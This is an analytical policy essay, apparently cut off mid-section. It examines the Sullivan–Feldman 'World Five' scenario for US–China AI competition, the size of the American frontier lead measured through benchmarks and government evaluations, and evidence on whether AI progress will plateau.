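# Keeping a lasting lead over China in AI through research, industry and early deployment

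## The scenario and the strategy proposed for it

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence by a wide margin. American organisations produced forty notable AI models in 2024, Chinese ones fifteen and European ones three, according to Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. How the United States should try to stay ahead depends a good deal on what AI becomes. In one possible future, AI becomes powerful enough to change science, industry and war but stops short of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself repeatedly. The best systems are slow and costly for rivals to match, but China still spends heavily to get there first. Neither country wins outright, and the contest lasts for decades. The patient strategy proposed for this future combines steady research funding, a stronger industrial base (the factories, suppliers, skilled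 workers, materials and power supply that let a country build at scale), and early, wide use of capable AI at home and abroad.

The scenario comes from Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025 and now teaches at Harvard. Feldman, a law student at Yale, previously built AI systems in the US government. They object that people who argue confidently about AI policy usually assume a particular future without saying so. Someone who wants to put the money into frontier research assumes that breakthroughs are hard to copy, while someone who wants to spread American systems abroad often assumes the reverse. Sullivan and Feldman therefore lay out eight possible futures, which they call worlds, without predicting which will occur, and work out what Washington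 should do in each. The scenario described above is their World Five.

### Frontier models, compute and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. "General" means that one model handles many kinds of task, such as writing code, answering chemistry questions and operating a computer. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how strongly each part of an artificial neural network affects the next. Training sets these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the result with narrower examples and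 with rewards for good answers. A model that led the field two years ago is no longer a frontier model, even though it works as well as it did then, so a country that wants to keep its lead has to continue developing more capable models.

Compute is the computing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the research group Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. By this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100s. Pre-training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development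 compute in 2024, with about a tenth of that going to final runs, the ones that produce released models. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models never released. Final runs took about 23% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

A trained model uses compute every time it answers, a process called inference, and it uses much more when it works through a problem step by step first. A shortage of chips therefore limits both how many ideas a country's researchers can try and how many users its companies can serve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide.

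An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download it, run it on their own chips and retrain it for their own purposes. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers send requests over the internet. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once it is released, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. Publishing the weights does not give others the chips, the training data or the experience used to make the model, so a country that relies on other people's open models may still be unable to build the next one. Keeping weights closed is only partial protection, since a rival can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one to acquire some of the same abilities, a method called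 distillation.

### Three questions and eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman sort the possible futures by three questions with two answers each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

They first ask whether AI progress will continue to superintelligence or level off. They call the second outcome "bounded and jagged" intelligence. It is bounded because progress hits limits, at least for a while, and jagged because a system may be superb at mathematics or coding and still struggle with judgement or physical work. Bounded AI nonetheless has large scientific, economic and military uses. Segal reports that many leaders of the frontier companies expect the gains from larger models, more data and more compute to continue, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years, while other researchers are more sceptical.

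The next question is how easily a country can catch up with another's breakthrough. Catching up is easy if rivals can steal weights, distil a published model or train cleverly on older chips, and hard if frontier capability depends on more than the model itself, such as proprietary hardware, unusual datasets, skilled people and institutions that know how to use them. Sullivan and Feldman allow that a rival may copy the software easily while the hardware and human skill remain out of reach. Catching up can therefore count as "hard" in their sense even when rivals copy a fair amount, which makes the condition easier to meet than it sounds and also harder to check.

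The last question is whether China is racing, which would mean funding huge training runs and competing laboratories to reach the frontier. If it is not racing, China would concentrate on adopting and spreading AI, imitate American advances once they appear, and occasionally produce a large model, partly to spur the United States into focusing on the frontier. Different Chinese institutions may pursue different strategies, so Sullivan and Feldman judge by what the system as a whole does.

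| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What the United States would face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | A period as the only AI superpower |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Dangerous systems spreading everywhere |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief lead that others can soon erase |
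| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long, grinding contest in innovation |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread systems |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | A contest over deployment, much like the one over 5G |

Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that the boxes simplify, since each answer is one end of a scale and the answers affect one another. Washington can make catching up harder by tightening its export controls, the rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or services abroad or require a licence for it. Beijing's decision whether to race will depend partly on how it judges the other two questions. If it thought copying was easy, it would have less reason to pay to be first, so cases where China races and cases where copying is hard probably overlap more often than a count of boxes would suggest.

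### World Five

The stakes in World Five are high, though lower than they would be with superintelligence in reach. Sullivan and Feldman's advice for it is short, and comes to this:

- Invest in research and development, below emergency levels, and support it with long-term industrial policy that builds up robotics and advanced manufacturing.
- Push AI quickly into American industry and the armed forces.
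- Spread American and allied systems abroad early, so that users know them and depend on them before Chinese alternatives take hold.
- Keep models and data centres secure.
- Use export controls to slow China, but take care that they do not hinder deployment abroad.

Here they worry more about people misusing AI in biology, cyberattacks or war than about AI escaping human control. They also expect investors to misjudge the turning points, either by declaring a bubble before the technology reaches its potential or by spending long after it has matured. That is presumably one reason to want public funding that does not rise and fall with the market.

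The advice to sign up users quickly makes sense even if rivals find the frontier hard to reach, because many buyers do not need a frontier model. A model that is some way behind can take a large share of the market if it is cheap and well integrated, and Chinese firms have won markets this way before. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Bajraktari, who runs a Washington think tank on technological competition, gave 5G, drones and solar panels as examples at a Harvard forum in October 2026 and saw China's open-weight models as the same method at work. At the same event, Sullivan put the American lead at about six months and credited it largely to chips. The difficulty of copying frontier models protects a lead in capability but does much less to protect a lead in users, which American firms would have to win separately.

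Changing any one of the three answers changes the advice. If superintelligence were in reach, as in World One, Sullivan and Feldman would consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls as far as enforcement allowed, and put talks with China about loss of control at the centre of policy. If China were out of the race, as in World Six, the United States could focus more on safety and choose which systems to spread instead of spreading them as fast as possible. If copying were easy, as in World Seven, secrecy would achieve little, investors would underfund research whose returns they could not keep, and export controls would be less effective. The United States might then do better to give away safe versions of key systems than to guard them. Early deployment abroad is therefore sound advice in World Seven as well as in World Five, and securing models is also sound in World One. The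 measured pace of research spending is riskier, because a government that planned for World Five but found itself in World One would have moved too slowly when delay does the most harm.

Sullivan and Feldman do not say that World Five, or any other world, is the most likely. They tell policymakers to choose their own base case, test each proposal against it, and hedge against the most dangerous alternatives. Sullivan's public remarks elsewhere do not favour World Five either. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), the interviewer, Walter Isaacson, suggested that World One might be the most likely. Sullivan neither agreed nor disagreed, but replied that many people, including the heads of major American AI companies, believe they are living in it. He later called easy catch-up "totally credible" because Chinese companies use distillation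 to follow American releases so quickly.

Sullivan (2026) supplied much of the detail a few months later in *The Tech High Ground*, which covers competition with China across several technologies, including biotechnology and clean energy. He did not tie his proposals to any of the eight worlds, but they fit World Five closely. He argues that the contest has no end date and that the work will take decades. He would restore federal research funding to the high levels of the 1960s, the decade of the Moon programme, which is more than "below emergency levels" might suggest. He thinks engineering know-how follows factories when they leave a country, so a nation that stops making things eventually gets worse at inventing them. Drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, he also argues that an invention has to spread through an economy before it does much for productivity, and he thinks the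 Soviet Union failed at this.

### The strategy as an argument

Put together, these proposals rest on seven premises:

1. AI stays bounded. It becomes very useful, but its progress meets limits, at least for a long while.
2. Copying is hard. Matching a rival's advance is slow and costly, even for someone who knows that it is possible.
3. China races for the frontier, and does not simply follow and spread what others invent.
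4. Research funding moves the frontier, so that money spent now buys a lead later.
5. Industrial capacity turns ideas into lasting power.
6. Early deployment builds strength at home and dependence abroad.
7. The lead is worth its cost.

If all seven premises hold, the United States has good reason to fund research, factories and early adoption for decades. The following sections test each premise.

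Premises 1 to 3 are the World Five answers to Sullivan and Feldman's questions. They describe a situation that American policy can influence only at the margins. Premises 4 to 6 are claims about cause and effect, and they could be false even if the world matched World Five exactly. For example, private companies might already be paying for all the research that matters, or foreign customers might switch suppliers whenever a cheaper model came out. Each of these three premises supports a different part of the programme, so if one were false, there would still be a case for the other parts.

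Premise 7 is a value judgement, and a programme could succeed in every other respect without meeting it. Sullivan would count the whole effort as a failure if the United States pulled ahead of China on some measure but did not make its own people more secure or give them greater opportunity.

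## What a frontier lead is and how large the American one is

At Harvard in October 2026, Sullivan estimated the American lead at about six months. Other estimates from that year range from a lead that has almost disappeared to one of about eight months. They disagree partly because of the tests and partly because people use the word "lead" for several advantages, and a country can have one without the others.

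### Four kinds of lead

A country has a frontier lead if its best models are more capable than anyone else's. Analysts measure this lead with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and usually state it in months.

A country can also lead in how much AI work it can run. If two countries had equally good models but one had enough chips to run ten times as many copies, the one with more chips could write more software and run more experiments. Benchmarks would not show this difference because they test one copy at a time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the American share of the AI compute installed since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%. Another kind of lead is in how widely people use AI. A country whose companies and armed forces all use last year's models might gain more than a country with a better model and few users.

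Laboratories also have models they have not released. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic's employees could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. The public got a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, fifteen weeks after the employees got access. The employees may have started with a weaker version, so the true delay could be shorter. Chinese companies may hold models back too, and outsiders cannot measure either side's unreleased models. Almost every published estimate therefore compares released models.

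### Looking backward and looking forward

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. Analysts can calculate it from past scores and release dates, and they nearly always mean this lag when they say "months behind". The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. Any figure for it is a forecast, because it depends on future chips, staff and ideas. It is more useful to a government deciding whether to pay for a breakthrough, because it is how long the breakthrough would stay exclusive.

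The two lags differ when the two sides improve at different speeds. Suppose the leader is G points ahead on some scale and has been gaining *a* points a year, while the follower will gain *b* points a year. Then:

- backward-looking lag = G / *a*
- forward-looking lag = G / *b*

If the leader is 7 points ahead and has been gaining 14 points a year, the follower is six months behind, because the leader had the follower's current score six months ago. To reach the leader's current score, the follower will need more than eight months if it gains 10 points a year, or four months if it gains 21.

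Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives figures for calculating both the backward-looking and the forward-looking lag between open-weight and closed models. The figures are for the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones did, which is 0.8 of a doubling. The closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, so the backward-looking lag was 0.8 × 5.5, or about 4.4 months. The open models' task length doubled every 3.9 months. If that pace continued, the forward-looking lag would be 0.8 × 3.9, or about 3.1 months.

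scaling01 found the opposite for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Looking backward, Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Looking forward, the trend in Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after that model's launch and nearly eight months after Kimi K3's. Mythos Preview was a large step up, and a step up by the leader lengthens only the forward-looking lag, because it doesn't change the date on which the leader passed the follower's present level.

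### From test scores to months

A benchmark gives a percentage. To turn percentages from many benchmarks into a single scale, researchers often use item response theory, a method that comes from the design of exams for people. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

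σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) solves that task half the time. Researchers fit the values of θ and δ that best match the record of successes and failures. Because they estimate task difficulty as well as model capability, they can compare models that took different tests.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used this method on V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks covering cyberattacks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 on the combined scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take 28 points.

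On this scale, every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure. A 460-point lead therefore makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times V4 Pro's (3^(460/200)). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time (12.5 / 13.5). If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 58% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 99% of the time, so the gap looks much smaller on easy tests.

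CAISI converted the score into months by finding when American models had reached V4 Pro's level. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, released in August 2025, which put it about eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the lag had appeared to be only about two months.

### Weak points in CAISI's method

Most of the 460 points come from three of the nine benchmarks. V4 Pro was 33 to 39 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on abstract puzzles, hacking challenges, and rewriting programs in a different programming language, but within seven percentage points on the other six. CAISI gave each of its five domains equal weight, so the puzzles alone counted as much as all three mathematics tests. CAISI also inferred V4 Pro's score on the hacking challenges from a sample of them.

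CAISI wrote the program-rewriting test and keeps it private so that developers can't train on the answers. This means outsiders can't check the questions, and CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China. In its favour, CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to rule out a faulty set-up.

The formula is limited too, because it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well, whereas Epoch AI estimates how sharply each benchmark does so. CAISI also capped the amount of text that models could process on long tasks, rather than the spending. V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, so a buyer with a fixed budget could let it work for longer.

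The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a different set of benchmarks, provides a rough check. Epoch AI scored V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150, so CAISI's eight-month estimate looks about right for V4 Pro. The estimate is less certain for China as a whole, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored 151.0. The American frontier had passed that level between early October and mid-November 2025, five to six and a half months before K2.6's release.

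### The lead since 2023

Every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and that the lag stayed between four and 14 months. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model's score and counted back to the last day when the best American model scored no more than one point higher. On this record, the American lead has lasted because American companies kept releasing better models as Chinese models caught up with earlier ones.

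A month of lag represents more capability now than it did in early 2024. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason step by step, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. At that rate, a seven-month lag equals about 8 points and a four-month lag about 5. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when the best models were gaining only about 6 points a year, so it amounted to about 7 points. By 2026, American companies were gaining about 7 points every six months.

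The estimated lead also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones in the first five months of 2026. It puts the lag at four months if an open model counts as level when the closed one is not clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores, and at six months if the open model must score higher. Dividing the 8-point gap by the yearly rate of improvement gives about seven months.

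### Estimates from the second half of 2026

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and for most of 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are therefore a fair guide to how far China lags behind the United States.

Two government bodies examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general capability and cyberattacks, while AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked only at cyberattacks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index to assess the cyberattack capability of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. The newest model in these comparisons is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) places it on a general index from the company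 Artificial Analysis, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers its performance in simulated cyberattacks.

| Chinese model | Source | What the tests covered | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI | General capability | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI | Cyberattacks | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | AISI | Cyberattacks, short and long tasks | 4 months on short tasks, 7 on long ones |
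| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Raschka | General capability | About 3 months in December |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | AISI | Long simulated cyberattacks | About 4 months at release |

The estimates disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the lag in cyberattacks was between six and ten months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed. On general capability, Epoch AI found that the lag of open models had grown slightly, from an average of three months before October 2025 to four in early 2026.

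Raschka's figure also depends on the day the lag is measured. An American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on 1 September. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users 52 days later, on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, because it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. On that day, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337. This 31-point lead doesn't change the 93-day lag, but Moonshot has to close it to catch up.

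UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) illustrates what such a gap means in practice. The testers had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. In a separate test with 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the top models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did not do so in any.

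The network had no defenders, so even the strongest results are weak evidence of how the models would do in an attack on a well-guarded company. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's place on the testers' overall trend line is much less certain than the other models' because it is based only on the browser test.

### Why the measures disagree

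Stanford University's AI Index 2026, by contrast, found that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". This finding rests on a public leaderboard where the best American model led by 2.7%. On such leaderboards, people see two answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer, and the votes produce ratings like those of chess players. A percentage of such a rating means little, because the zero point is arbitrary. If the leader were rated 1,500, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, and the leader would win about 56 of every 100 votes. That is good evidence that many users would be nearly as happy with a Chinese model, which matters a great deal for sales. But the votes reveal little about performance on hard tasks, since voters mostly ask things that both models can do and may not notice which answer is right.

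Even among benchmarks that don't rely on voting, the choice of benchmark can change the measured lead by months. scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months using Epoch AI's method. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index is agent tasks and fairly short coding problems, at which Kimi K3 is strong. By October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on that index. Willison notes that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and that the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3 included no tests of cyberattacks, biology or very long documents.

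Private tests usually show a longer lag than public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models eight to ten months behind on the private ones and four to six months behind on the public ones, probably because their developers tune them harder for tests they can see. Private results deserve more weight in judging how hard the frontier is to reach, because a model tuned for a test may do worse on unfamiliar work.

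The gap matters less to the many buyers who do not need a frontier model, because they can pay less for a weaker one. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. A military or laboratory that needs to solve the hardest problems, and can afford the closed model, would still choose it.

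Release dates probably make the American lead look shorter than it is. scaling01 estimates that more thorough safety testing could add about a month to American companies' release times, and suspects that these companies were holding back their strongest models in July 2026 because of legal uncertainty over the models' possible use in cyberattacks and weapons. If a Chinese company releases a model as soon as it is ready while an American one waits three months, the lag measured by release dates will be three months too short. The extra lead is of limited use to the rest of the country, since only the laboratory and its chosen partners can work with the model until release.

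## Whether AI progress will level off, and what that would do to a lead

The American lead has depended on steadily producing better models. The strategy's first premise, that AI stays bounded, implies that models will eventually stop improving.

### What a plateau would look like

Bounded AI is the claim that AI's capabilities have a ceiling, but a slowdown, a pause or a lack of progress in some kinds of work can look much like a ceiling for a while.

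| Pattern | What happens | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded AI | General capability stops rising well short of superintelligence | For several years, more compute and new methods bring no gains on fresh, hard tests of many kinds | The best models keep gaining on such tests |
| Slow progress | Capability keeps rising, but by less each year than before | Gains shrink and then hold at a lower rate | Gains return to the old rate, or stop |
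| Uneven progress | Some abilities race ahead of others | Coding improves quickly while judgement or physical work barely changes | The weak areas start to catch up |
| Temporary pause | Capability stalls, then rises again | Gains resume after a new method or a larger training run | The stall outlasts several generations of models and chips |

One flat quarter is very weak evidence that AI progress has reached a plateau. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best score rose by only 0.3 points between the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and the middle of November. Then Google's Gemini 3 Pro added almost 3 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro another 2. By 11 December the best score was 5 points above GPT-5's, about what the usual rate of 14 points a year would give for those four months. The margin of error on a single model's score is also often about as wide as a normal quarter's progress.

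A single benchmark is a worse guide, because scores flatten near 100% even if models keep improving. In the exam-style formula that CAISI uses, a model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If its capability then rises one unit at a time, that chance rises to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so equal improvements produce smaller and smaller gains in the score.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can show that AI is "hitting the wall", or improving exponentially, without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. AI has no such scale. Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since late 2024, while the length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, even though both measures cover much the same models. This is a good objection to claims that progress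 is speeding up or slowing down, but it has less force against a claim that progress has stopped, because stretching the scale would not make a flat line rise.

### The evidence against a plateau

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts. From 2019 to 2025, this length took a little over six months to double. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase every year.

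Experienced forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would manage tasks that take people about 24 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was already about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of METR's tasks and few long ones remained. Adding more long tasks would require a lot of skilled work, since timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours if they all finished on schedule.

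METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would change the slope.

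AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model, including a way to multiply very large whole numbers in slightly fewer steps than most experts had thought possible. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. A few mistakes in a large batch don't suggest that the model has reached its limit, but people will probably have a lot of checking to do.

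The evidence from inside the laboratories bears most directly on premise 1, because AI that does AI research could push the frontier past the point where human researchers would have stalled. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and had Claude rate how much of the work AI had done on each. Claude did none of the work fully independently. Claude may have overrated its own usefulness, but that could explain so large a rise only if the ratings had become far more generous since February.

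METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the assessment was not a controlled experiment.

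The 26% share of the work could not account for such an increase alone. If Claude did that share instantly and nothing else changed, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the increase would have to come from AI's help with work that people still lead, or from causes unrelated to AI labour. The first is plausible because AI collaborates on more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development.

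### Where AI is still weak

METR also gave models research tasks that call for judgement. In one, the models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

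Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from a reward for success. The method works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress has accelerated mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. Choosing a research direction is much harder to reward, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

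Physical work, such as tidying a kitchen, has a similar problem. A robot's attempt takes as long as the chore does, each kitchen is different, and a failed attempt may break something. Developers can have a coding model make thousands of attempts at once and see immediately which programs run. This unevenness is the part of Sullivan and Feldman's description of bounded and jagged AI that best fits present-day AI.

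Benchmarks also overstate how reliable AI is in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used benchmark scores to project the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, then compared the projections with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. The projected lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's records showed for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the projection was 26.7 hours, 133 times the length of about 12 minutes in OpenAI's records.

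An 80% success rate is a hard standard to meet if some requests are impossible. If a quarter were, even a perfect agent would score only 75%. By a lower standard, OpenAI's agents look much more capable. According to The Rundown AI, their success rate on tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may be due to OpenAI's researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace researchers, but they are not evidence of a plateau.

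### What could slow progress down

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. If AI made three quarters of a project instantaneous, it would still take a quarter of the original time, however clever the AI was. OpenAI also expects that compute may limit research more as other obstacles disappear.

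Some economists think that extra researchers, human or artificial, add little unless compute grows with them, so a shortage of compute for experiments could stop AI from accelerating its own development. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of the pace has already ruled out the strongest versions of this view, but that the shortage could still begin to matter later. Some useful methods may also work only in very large training runs, and AI researchers could not discover those without more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is less cautious, stressing METR's conclusion that no bottleneck is in sight. He says that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders have little way to check METR's conclusion.

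Reinforcement learning may also have given developers a boost they cannot repeat. A company that raises reinforcement learning's share of its training compute from 5% to 50% gives it ten times as much compute without buying more chips. The next tenfold increase would need far more compute in total, and therefore more electricity, which Sullivan and Feldman name as a possible bottleneck on overall progress. Developers could also run short of useful training data if they cannot find enough new tasks whose answers a computer can check. Any of these limits would probably slow progress before stopping it.

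AI progress shows no general plateau in late 2026. It is fast and uneven, and the weak areas that METR has tested are improving too. Premise 1 could still be true, since the limit could lie some way above today's models. But anyone who adopts the strategy now is betting on a limit that nobody has observed.

### What happens to the lead at a ceiling

If China trails by seven months, its average lag since 2023, and both countries gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the United States is about 8 points ahead. Suppose American models then reach a ceiling, while Chinese models keep improving at the same rate towards the same ceiling.

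| Months after the American models stop | Gap in points | Months China still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 | 7 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

If AI progress stopped, a seven-month US lead in models would be gone seven months later. The backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the United States reached China's current level, would give little warning. It would stay at seven months almost to the end, because each month China would reach a level that the United States had reached exactly seven months earlier, until China reached the final level.

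A gradual ceiling would take longer to erase the lead. If the distance between American models and the ceiling halved every year, and China followed the same path seven months later, the gap between the two countries would also halve every year, from 8 points to 4 after one year and to 1 after three. If both countries instead slowed to half speed but kept improving, the gap would stay at 8 points and the lag would eventually double to 14 months.

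If China's best models became as good as America's, the United States would need some other advantage to stay ahead. Judging by the two countries' shares of recently installed compute, it could run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model as China could. Factories, skilled people and a large user base could also outlast a lead in models, although each would need constant upkeep.

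The other possibility is that AI keeps improving in ways that a general test doesn't measure. Companies might make models much cheaper or more dependable, or build robots and specialised scientific systems around them. World Five only makes sense if something like this happens, because a long contest in innovation is only possible while there is more to invent.

One objection is that the two countries might not face the same limit. If the limit were compute, the country with fewer chips would level off at a lower point, and the gap could last as long as the shortage did. Davidson's point about methods that work only at large scale makes this more plausible. The United States could instead level off first if its companies ran short of electricity. If the limit were the methods themselves, both countries would probably level off at about the same point, unless one could keep a better method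 secret.

AI progress could level off at a lower ceiling in one country than in the other, but that wouldn't guarantee a lasting lead based on models alone. The country with the lower ceiling could raise it by acquiring whatever it lacked, so the lead would depend on how long the shortage lasted. If the country lacked compute, it would need more chips, power and factories.

### Investors and the risk of a bust

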